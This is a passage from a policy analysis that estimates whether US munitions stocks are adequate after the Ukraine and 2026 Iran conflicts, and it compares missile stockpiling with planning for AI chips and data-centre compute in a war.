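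The data behind these averages are poor. Only 35 of 85 separate major programmes had usable production rates. One satellite office had entered yearly figures as monthly ones, which implied a surge rate of 48 large satellites a year, and some offices seemed to have set their surge rate by tripling their normal rate. Replacement time can also mislead, because a larger inventory takes longer to replace. Halving the number of Apaches would cut their replacement time to about 2.5 years but weaken the Army. The rise in replacement time between 1999 and 2020 may therefore reflect larger inventories as well as lost factory capacity.

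Cancian chose the measure because data existed for many weapons, but acknowledged that the real task in wartime is to replace losses. He estimated separately that an intense war would destroy about 1% of the American tank force each day, or about 390 tanks a month. Replacements from training units and repair shops would keep the armoured brigades at full strength for about two months. By the tenth month, the brigades would have 158 tanks, enough for two of the original 15 brigades.

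### War games against China

War games are another way to estimate how many weapons a war would use. *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, a 2023 CSIS report, found in a series of war games that the United States would probably run out of some long-range precision weapons in less than a week of fighting over Taiwan. Factories cannot increase output that quickly, so a shortage of this kind depends entirely on the stock held when the war starts.

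A 2024 game that CSIS ran with a committee of the House of Representatives shows how uncertain the figures for missile use are. The American side fired 500 JASSM-ERs, long-range missiles that aircraft launch at targets on land, in the first three weeks. Ruhe and Cicurel point out that this was about half of what US forces used in 39 days against Iran in 2026. The daily rates are close, though, at 24 in the game and 28 in the war. For China, Ruhe and Cicurel doubled the Iranian figure to 2,200, so the 1,500 missiles left give an adequacy ratio of 0.68. At the game's daily rate, US forces would use about 930 missiles in 39 days, and the ratio would be 1.6.

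The more favourable figure is not very reassuring. The players also used up every LRASM, an anti-ship missile from the same production lines, and they may have fired fewer JASSM-ERs because they had other weapons early on. In addition, only about 425 of the 1,500 missiles were outside the Middle East, enough for 18 days at the rate of use in the game.

### What happened when Ukraine needed munitions

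Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested US surge capacity in practice. American forces were not fighting, but the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of weapons from its own stocks and then tried to replace them quickly. In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, Loidolt (2025) compared four guided weapons that the US Army manages.

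| Weapon | Purchases before the invasion | Production, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger, anti-aircraft | No US purchases for 18 years | New missiles due in mid-2026 at the earliest |
| Javelin, anti-tank | Barely enough to keep the line open | Up 14% |
| GMLRS, artillery rocket | Over 26,000 in 2017–2021, including foreign orders | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE, newest Patriot | Over 1,000 in 2015–2021 | Up over 100% |

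Shortages of parts and skilled workers held back missile production more than funding or paperwork did. The Army awarded a $624 million contract for Stingers within a month of Congress providing the funds. But suppliers no longer made some of the parts, so engineers had to redesign the seeker, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The maker of Javelin's rocket motor could not keep up. The Patriot's manufacturer, by contrast, had started to enlarge its plant in 2019 and had already planned to make 500 missiles a year.

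Loidolt concludes that buying weapons before the crisis explains the surge in production during it. But four weapons are a small sample, and the amount bought does not predict the size of the increase, since the Army and its partners bought far more GMLRS rockets than Patriots. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that a nearly stopped production line can't surge. After a 1982 exercise, the Pentagon similarly concluded that six months of surge would raise output only negligibly, because some components were slow to make, equipment was scarce and some parts had a single supplier.

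Simple weapons fared better but still missed the target. The Pentagon wanted to make 100,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month by October 2025. In March 2026 the Army was making about 36,000, as Vandiver (2026) reported from an inspector general's findings, up from 14,000 according to Army Times. The main cause of the shortfall was a $469 million plant in Texas that had not produced any shells to Army specifications. The target was itself only about a tenth of the Army's 1992 monthly capacity for artillery shells of all sizes.

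### The campaign against Iran

In 2026 the United States fought Iran for 39 days before a ceasefire on 8 April. According to CSIS's April analysis, *Last Rounds?*, US forces may have used more than half of their prewar stocks of four of seven key weapons. The Pentagon keeps its stocks secret, so CSIS estimated them by adding up past deliveries from budget documents, assuming that missiles last 20 years, and subtracting the missiles reported fired and 5% for training and tests.

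It still concluded that enough munitions remained for any plausible continuation of the war. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but a week later its drone launches had dropped by 83% and its ballistic missile launches by 90%. Once US forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs that cost under $100,000 instead of using $2.6 million JASSMs. An analyst who assumed that the rate of use in the first four days would last the whole war would have overestimated the need several times over.

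Replacing the missiles is slower. The next table compares two estimates for four of them. The first divides the number used by the normal production rate, as Ruhe and Cicurel did, and the surge column uses their surge rates instead. The last column gives the dates by which deliveries should restore prewar stocks, from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* and, for Patriot, from the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years* (2026), which covers the same May estimate. THAAD interceptors stop ballistic missiles at greater heights than Patriots, and Tomahawks are cruise missiles that ships fire at targets on land.

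| Weapon | Used | Years at normal rate | Years at surge rate | From delivery schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 Patriot | 1,200 | 1.8 | 0.6 | mid-2029, about 3 years |
| THAAD | 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 | end of 2029, about 3.5 years |
| Tomahawk | 850 | 3.4 | 1.4 | late 2030, about 4.5 years |
| JASSM | 1,100 | 3.4 | 1.3 | up to a year |

The production rates are what factories could make if they had orders, while the delivery schedules depend on what the government has already ordered. The Navy had bought few Tomahawks, so existing orders will not restore the stock, and the 785 it requested for 2027 will not start to arrive until March 2030. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, so many are already on the way. For the next three years the schedules are the better guide, since a missile ordered in 2026 can rarely arrive before 2029. CSIS divides the wait for the 2027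 JASSM order into about 6 months to sign a contract, 36 months until the first delivery and 11 more until the last.

The share that goes to other buyers also matters. The United States gets about half of the Patriots produced, and allies get the rest. Dividing 1,200 by half of the normal output gives 3.7 years instead of 1.8. Governments can change this share quickly. Earlier budget documents showed no THAAD deliveries to US forces between August 2023 and April 2027, but newer ones show deliveries throughout 2026, apparently because the Pentagon moved its own orders ahead of its allies'.

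Listed surge rates are also hard to reach. Budget documents list a surge rate of 2,000 Patriots a year with existing tools, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, plans to reach that level only by 2030. A study that relied on the listed rate would estimate that Lockheed could replace the Patriots used in the war in about seven months.

### Are the shortages overstated?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in May that the munitions issue had been "foolishly and unhelpfully overstated", and that the military had plenty of what it needed. The White House has also rejected reports of shortages. Fakti.bg's *White House rejects reports of missile shortages due to Iran* observes that the two sides use different criteria. The administration means enough for its current aims, while its critics mean enough for a long war or a second crisis elsewhere.

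Ruhe and Cicurel's figures show how much depends on that choice. They propose holding 3.5 times what the Iran campaign used, which would cover a war with China at twice the Iranian level, a regional war at the Iranian level, and a reserve of half that level. The table divides their estimates of remaining stocks by each requirement.

| Weapon | Another campaign like Iran | War with China | Both, plus a reserve |
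|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 Patriot | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| THAAD | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Tomahawk | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.76 |
| JASSM-ER | 1.4 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The administration is close to right about another campaign like the first. Stocks of two weapons are more than enough and stocks of the other two fall slightly short, though renewed fighting might need fewer interceptors if Iran launched fewer missiles. None of the four stocks meets the full requirement. The multiplier of two for China is a rough assumption, and the Tomahawk result is less certain than it looks because the count of 850 missiles used covers only the first month. With the later count of about 1,000, the Tomahawk ratio for China falls to 1.05.

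Estimates of the remaining stocks also differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion about interceptors. El Balad's *نيويورك تايمز*, a December news report from Egypt, cites New York Times figures of over 1,500 Patriots used and fewer than 1,700 left. Even 1,700 would give a ratio of 0.71 for a war with China. For THAAD, Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* cites a CSIS estimate that US forces had 452 interceptors before the war and used up to 48% of them, while CNN's sources put the share used near 80%. The resulting ratios for a war with China are 0.59 and 0.2.

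*Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), a CSIS update from November, found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short. By then US forces had used between a third and two-thirds of the key weapons, including in operations after the ceasefire (Interfax, *Пентагон израсходовал запасы критически важных ракет большой дальности*). The update again found enough to resume the war against Iran but raised serious concerns about China. US forces may have to rely on weapons with ranges under 300 miles (Fletcher, 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*). Those weapons are plentiful, but aircraft have to fly closer to enemy defences to use them.

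The weapons sent to Ukraine, which Hegseth also blamed, explain little of the shortage except for Patriots, of which Ukraine received about 600. Of the 102 kinds of equipment that the United States gave Ukraine, only four had a role in the air war against Iran, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. The paper puts more weight on planning decisions in the 1990s, when the Pentagon expected short regional wars and encouraged firms to merge. The number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5. The remaining firms organised themselves for efficient peacetime production, so they had little spare capacity when the Pentagon wanted to surge output in 2022.

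Others accept that the shortages are real but think the United States can fix them. The strongest evidence is in CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from August 2026. In July the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to triple Patriot production by 2030. Other agreements would raise THAAD capacity from 96 to 400 a year and Tomahawk output to more than 1,000 a year. Listed companies with such agreements spent 31% more on plant and equipment in the second quarter than a year earlier.

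Cheaper missiles could arrive sooner than Tomahawks, which take 34 months from contract to first delivery. The defence company Anduril agreed in May 2026 to supply a ground-launched cruise missile and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. The Air Force plans to request more than 27,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years. These weapons would help with attacks on land targets, but Patriot and THAAD have no good substitute yet against ballistic missiles, and the Army only began looking for cheaper interceptors in 2026.

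The plans also depend on money that Congress has not yet approved, as 92% of the 3,203 Patriots requested for 2027 rely on a budget bill that may not pass. If Congress approves the money and output rises steadily from 650 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030, the United States could add the 3,100 Patriots that Ruhe and Cicurel think it lacks by mid-2029, provided it keeps every one. If allies continue to receive half, reaching that number would take until early 2031.

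## How far does the comparison with defence carry over?

Studies of chips and of munitions both divide supply by need, but few writers on AI compare the two directly. Most use defence comparisons to convey the scale of the AI build-out or to argue that governments should help with it. A smaller group asks how the armed forces would get computing power in a war, and their proposals depend on how closely chips resemble military supplies.

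### Mobilisation, oil and the atomic bomb

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the build-out "one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history". It puts this year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* compares AI with the wartime atomic bomb project, in which the Army built and guarded the sites where scientists worked.

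The word "mobilisation" can mislead. In the kind of mobilisation Cancian studied, a government converts industry to war production and pays for the output. Private companies are paying for most of the AI build-out because they expect a profit, and they can stop if they no longer expect one.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likens compute to both oil and steel-making capacity. The two comparisons have different implications because unused oil can be kept for later, while unused computing time is lost, like an idle shift at a steel mill.

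In May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), asked the leaders of Congress for "strategic compute", a dedicated government supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators. He compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, while recognising "that there are distinctions". OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal because it sells the kind of models that would run on such a supply. In an earlier letter, from October 2025, OpenAI proposed a reserve of the raw materials needed to make AI systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That proposal fits the comparison with oil better, because stored metal, unlike chips, doesn't become obsolete.

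### Priority access to computing in an emergency

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud companies and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The recommendation does not specify how much computing the military would get, how soon or for how long, or which other users would lose access.

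The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the US military's daily use of AI rose by 4,425% during the first 38 days of the war with Iran, to about 45 times its earlier level, and peaked at 20 billion tokens a day. Chip factories could not expand that fast, but the total was small. Epoch AI estimates that one Nvidia rack produces 10,400 output tokens a second on long requests. At that rate, about 22 racks could produce 20 billion tokens a day, out of roughly 48,000 racks in the world at the end of 2025. A model ten times as demanding would need about 220.

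DefenseScoop nonetheless described compute as a major bottleneck for the Pentagon in May, probably because the military is shorter of secure machines than of chips. Carroll's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* (2026) explains that classified work may run only in dedicated environments under government control, which rules out ordinary commercial data centres.

Carroll, a US Space Force major, argues against filling classified centres with spare chips because they would sit idle between crises, the government would compete with commercial buyers for scarce hardware, and the stock might still be too small for a war with China. She and the Special Competitive Studies Project prefer to copy the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Under that scheme, airlines commit selected aircraft by contract, and the military calls on them when its own aircraft cannot carry everything,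 according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. For computing, the government would negotiate the contracts and certify the data centres in peacetime.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a similar scheme during the COVID-19 pandemic, before the current shortage. By then, 43 governments, companies and universities had pooled their computers for more than 100 research projects. The organisers had no formal agreements at the start, so they could support only open, publishable research. Diverting the computers also delayed other scientific work. In August 2024 federal officials rehearsed the proposed reserve in two crisis scenarios, partly to find out what would keep agencies from taking part (Cohen and Patel, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, 2024).

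Data centres have little spare capacity for a reserve to draw on. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* points out that AI hardware costs so much more than the electricity to run it that owners have to keep it running around the clock. Each chip the military takes is therefore one somebody else is using.

Other arrangements give the military a permanent share of computing power. The Army leases land to commercial data centres in return for some of their computing power and expects one at Fort Bliss, Texas, to open in 2027. A provision in the House's annual defence bill could derail such projects, according to Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos plan to sell spy agencies and the Pentagon a version of CoreWeave's cloud that meets the rules for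 classified work.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the President put government orders ahead of others. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposed using it to buy chips for a public cloud. *Trump's DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the Trump administration extended the Act's use in 2026 to energy supplies, including grid equipment. At least at first, a priority order changes who gets chips or transformers but not the total supply. In the adequacy ratio, it raises one buyer's share and lowers everyone else's.

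A reserve of chips would not guarantee that the software works. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worrying that a model might go down or refuse a task in the middle of a fight.

### Where chips and munitions differ

Each missile can be used only once, and US forces used about half of their Patriots in 39 days against Iran, or more than 1% of the stock a day. At the 9% yearly loss rate derived from Meta's training run, AI chips are lost about fifty times more slowly. A stock of missiles therefore lasts for a limited number of days of fighting, whereas chips keep providing computing capacity for years.

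The difference is smaller in war, because an enemy can destroy chips too. Iranian forces have attacked large data centres in the Middle East, according to The Washington Times (2026). Tanks and aircraft resemble chips more closely than missiles do, because they keep working until they break or are destroyed.

Chips lose value much faster in storage than munitions do. CSIS describes munitions as staying in a bunker until there is a war or they expire, which it estimates takes 20 years. A stock of chips that covers three months of need would cover less than one month a year later if need keeps growing as fast as it has recently. But in both fields, old equipment keeps some value when the new kind is scarce. Owners still rent out A100 chips from 2020. CNAS's *Production Is Deterrence* (2023) recounts that the Pentagon, unable to make GMLRS rockets fast enough for Ukraine, combined old M26 rocket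 motors with small bombs that it had in plenty. The Army had earlier paid to destroy about 99,000 of those motors.

The growth in need matters more than the ageing, and it affects how a government should write a reserve contract. Suppose the Pentagon needs 400,000 H100-equivalents in an emergency and reserves 500,000, or 1.25 times its need. If its need grows 2.5-fold each year, that reserve covers half of it after one year and a fifth after two. A contract for a fixed share of the provider's capacity would keep the reserve at 1.25 times the need, as long as that capacity also grew 2.5-fold each year. Missile planners rarely face this problem, because the number of missiles needed for a given war changes slowly.

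A war plan sets a fixed requirement, whereas demand for AI depends on prices, revenue and how efficiently the software runs. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* treats demand as "nearly inexhaustible" and studies only supply, estimating that data-centre expansion will require 80 to 160 million leading chips. That approach can show how large an expansion might be, but not whether supply is enough, because it assumes almost no limit on demand.

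Wartime needs are less fixed than the plans suggest, though. At their peak, Russian forces in Ukraine fired 20,000 to 30,000 shells a day. They later rationed their fire to about a quarter of that, according to CNAS, and American instructors taught Ukrainian troops to use fewer shells. Projecting the Russian peak over a year gives 7 to 11 million shells, about four times the total at the rationed rate. Some AI scenarios, however, are as rigid as any war plan. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 needs the same compute whatever chips cost.

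Munitions makers depend mainly on one customer, the Pentagon, whose orders are erratic. It tends to favour ships and aircraft, which serve for 30 years and are visible to opponents, and to cut munitions when money is short. Many firms won't expand without contracts, according to CNAS. AI chip makers, by contrast, have far more demand than they can meet. The Pentagon is a minor customer in that market, since the nearly $30 billion it has requested for AI infrastructure in 2027 is less than 5% of what the largest technology companies are spending this year.

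TSMC has behaved much like a missile maker. Its capital spending fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, while its customers' spending on AI surged. Stratechery explains that this was rational because nearly all of a chip factory's costs come before it sells anything. TSMC therefore bears the loss if demand disappears, while its customers lose the sales if it builds too little. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said he was "very nervous" about spending $52–56 billion in 2026. A few large companies place most of the orders, so if several cut back together, chipmakers could face a sudden drop in demand like the one munitions makers faced after the Cold War.

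Chip estimates are easier to check than defence estimates, because anyone can compare them with company accounts, while governments keep munitions stocks and war plans secret. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's Blackwell sales was within 20% of the company's own figure. This advantage is mostly limited to sales by listed companies. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, for example, differ fourfold. Defence analysts often have better data on future production, because the Pentagon publishes production rates and delivery schedules for individual weapons, while TSMC does not publish even its current packaging capacity.

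### Methods that carry over

Defence planners state how long they assume a war will last, then judge whether supply is sufficient. In *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2025), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, notes that the 1991 Gulf War, won in under 100 hours, seemed to confirm that future wars would be short. The Board now thinks wars between great powers could last for years.

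AI requirements need the same precision. Carroll writes that access to commercial chips could let the military retrain a model in days instead of weeks. Suppose the retraining takes 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, finishing in three days would take about 48,000 H100s, while finishing in three weeks would take only about 7,000. A reserve of 20,000 would be ample for the three-week plan but less than half of what the three-day plan needs.

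The time needed to refill a stock is as useful a measure for data centres as for missiles. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. If an attack or a fire destroyed it, the lost chips would equal about 25 days of world sales at the early-2026 rate, and a buyer that received 12% of sales could replace them in about seven months. The site itself will have taken about two years to reach that size, and a large transformer can take two to four years to arrive. An analyst who looked only at chip output would therefore estimate months for a recovery that could take years.

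Planners also look for single suppliers deep in the chain, such as the maker of Javelin's rocket motor. One AI counterpart is T-glass, a glass cloth that stiffens the substrate, the small board on which a packaged chip sits. It expands very little when hot, so it keeps large packages from warping. The Japanese company Nittobo makes most of it. TrendForce reports that Nvidia secured T-glass, substrates and other materials early, while delays left other companies short and held back their products. It names Google as one company with strong demand. Whether world supply is enough can therefore depend on which designer's plans are being assessed.

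*Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the think tank FPRI, lists other weak points further from the chip, such as indium phosphide in the optical transceivers that link servers and rare-earth magnets in hard drives. For each such input, an analyst can ask how many firms make it, how much output they could add in a year, and how long a buyer would need to approve a substitute. If only one firm makes it and a substitute would take a long time to approve, stockpiling it may be a better use of money than stockpiling finished chips.

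The last useful question is whether orders are firm enough for suppliers to expand. CNAS recommends multiyear contracts for missiles because a supplier with several years of assured orders can justify new tools and staff. Wei says the factories TSMC pays for in 2026 will add almost no supply that year, a little in 2027 and significantly more in 2028 and 2029. Supply for a 2029 scenario therefore depends on what customers commit to now. An analyst can sort a chipmaker's expected orders into those already paid for, those under binding contract and those only forecast, and count on new factories mainly for the first two groups.

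### When a war cuts the chip supply

A war over Taiwan would stop most production of advanced chips while increasing military demand for computing. Defence methods apply most directly here.

Warning time is valuable, as it was for Patriots, but for finishing chips already in production rather than for expanding output. Chip lines are already full, so factories could not triple their output even with a year's notice. Packaging begins about eight weeks before sale, so eight weeks' notice would be enough to complete about 4 million H100-equivalents at the early-2026 rate and ship them off the island.

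Planners would also have to estimate losses from attacks, as they do for tanks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to harm rivals. Destroying two sites the size of Colossus 2 would remove about as many chips as would fail worldwide in a year at the 9% rate. Spreading the same chips among more sites would reduce what one attack could destroy but make large training runs harder.

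Once production stops, the main task is deciding who uses the existing chips. AI has a reserve that munitions lack, because a developer could pause much of its research and training and use those chips to serve users within days. Research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Pausing this work would delay the next model, much as the pandemic consortium delayed other science.

Military use alone would probably not exhaust the stock. By the earlier estimate, a war that needed 100 times the peak use in the Iran campaign would take about 2,200 racks, under 5% of those in place at the end of 2025. The estimate is rough because it covers the models and tasks of early 2026. The Special Competitive Studies Project also expects a war with China to need far more computing than the Pentagon now plans for. But the military would run out of secure capacity long before chips ran short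 worldwide.

### Two verdicts that go wrong

Copying the munitions calculation unchanged can make supply look far too low. Suppose a planner asks whether today's AI services could run through 2027 if no new chips arrived. Munitions planners divide stock by use, so the planner counts a month's output, about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, as stock and a year's purchases, about 26 million, as use. The ratio is 0.08, so the planner concludes that AI services would begin to shut down in February.

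The mistake is to treat purchases as consumption. Most chips bought in 2026 added capacity and did not replace worn-out chips.

| | Munitions method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 2.2 million in stock | 46 million sold, less 9% failures: 42 million |
| Need | 26 million, one year's purchases | 33–40 million in service at the end of 2026 |
| Ratio | 0.08 | 1.05–1.3 |

The corrected supply includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, so it assumes that the data centres for them will open and get power. Supply is still judged adequate unless the annual failure rate exceeds a threshold of 13% to 28%, depending on how many chips are already running. But if the need keeps growing, by a factor of 2.5 each year, the ratio of supply to need would be 0.4 to 0.5 at the end of 2027. That would be a serious shortage, though not the collapse that the munitions method predicts.

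The opposite error is to count every commercial data centre as a military reserve. The Defense Science Board recommends that the Pentagon count commercial and allied industry as part of its industrial base, which is sensible for a long war, when factories have years to convert. Suppose the military would need a million H100-equivalents within a week of a crisis. If half of the chips in service are in the United States, the country has about 18 million, so the ratio of supply to need is about 18.

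Most of those chips could not run the work. If the government had certified 10% of them for classified use, and their owners could release 40% of the certified chips within a week, 720,000 would be available and the ratio would be 0.72. Both percentages are invented, but their product has to be at least 5.6% for supply to be adequate. Under the current rules, no ordinary commercial chips can run classified work, so the true ratio depends entirely on the machines the government already controls.
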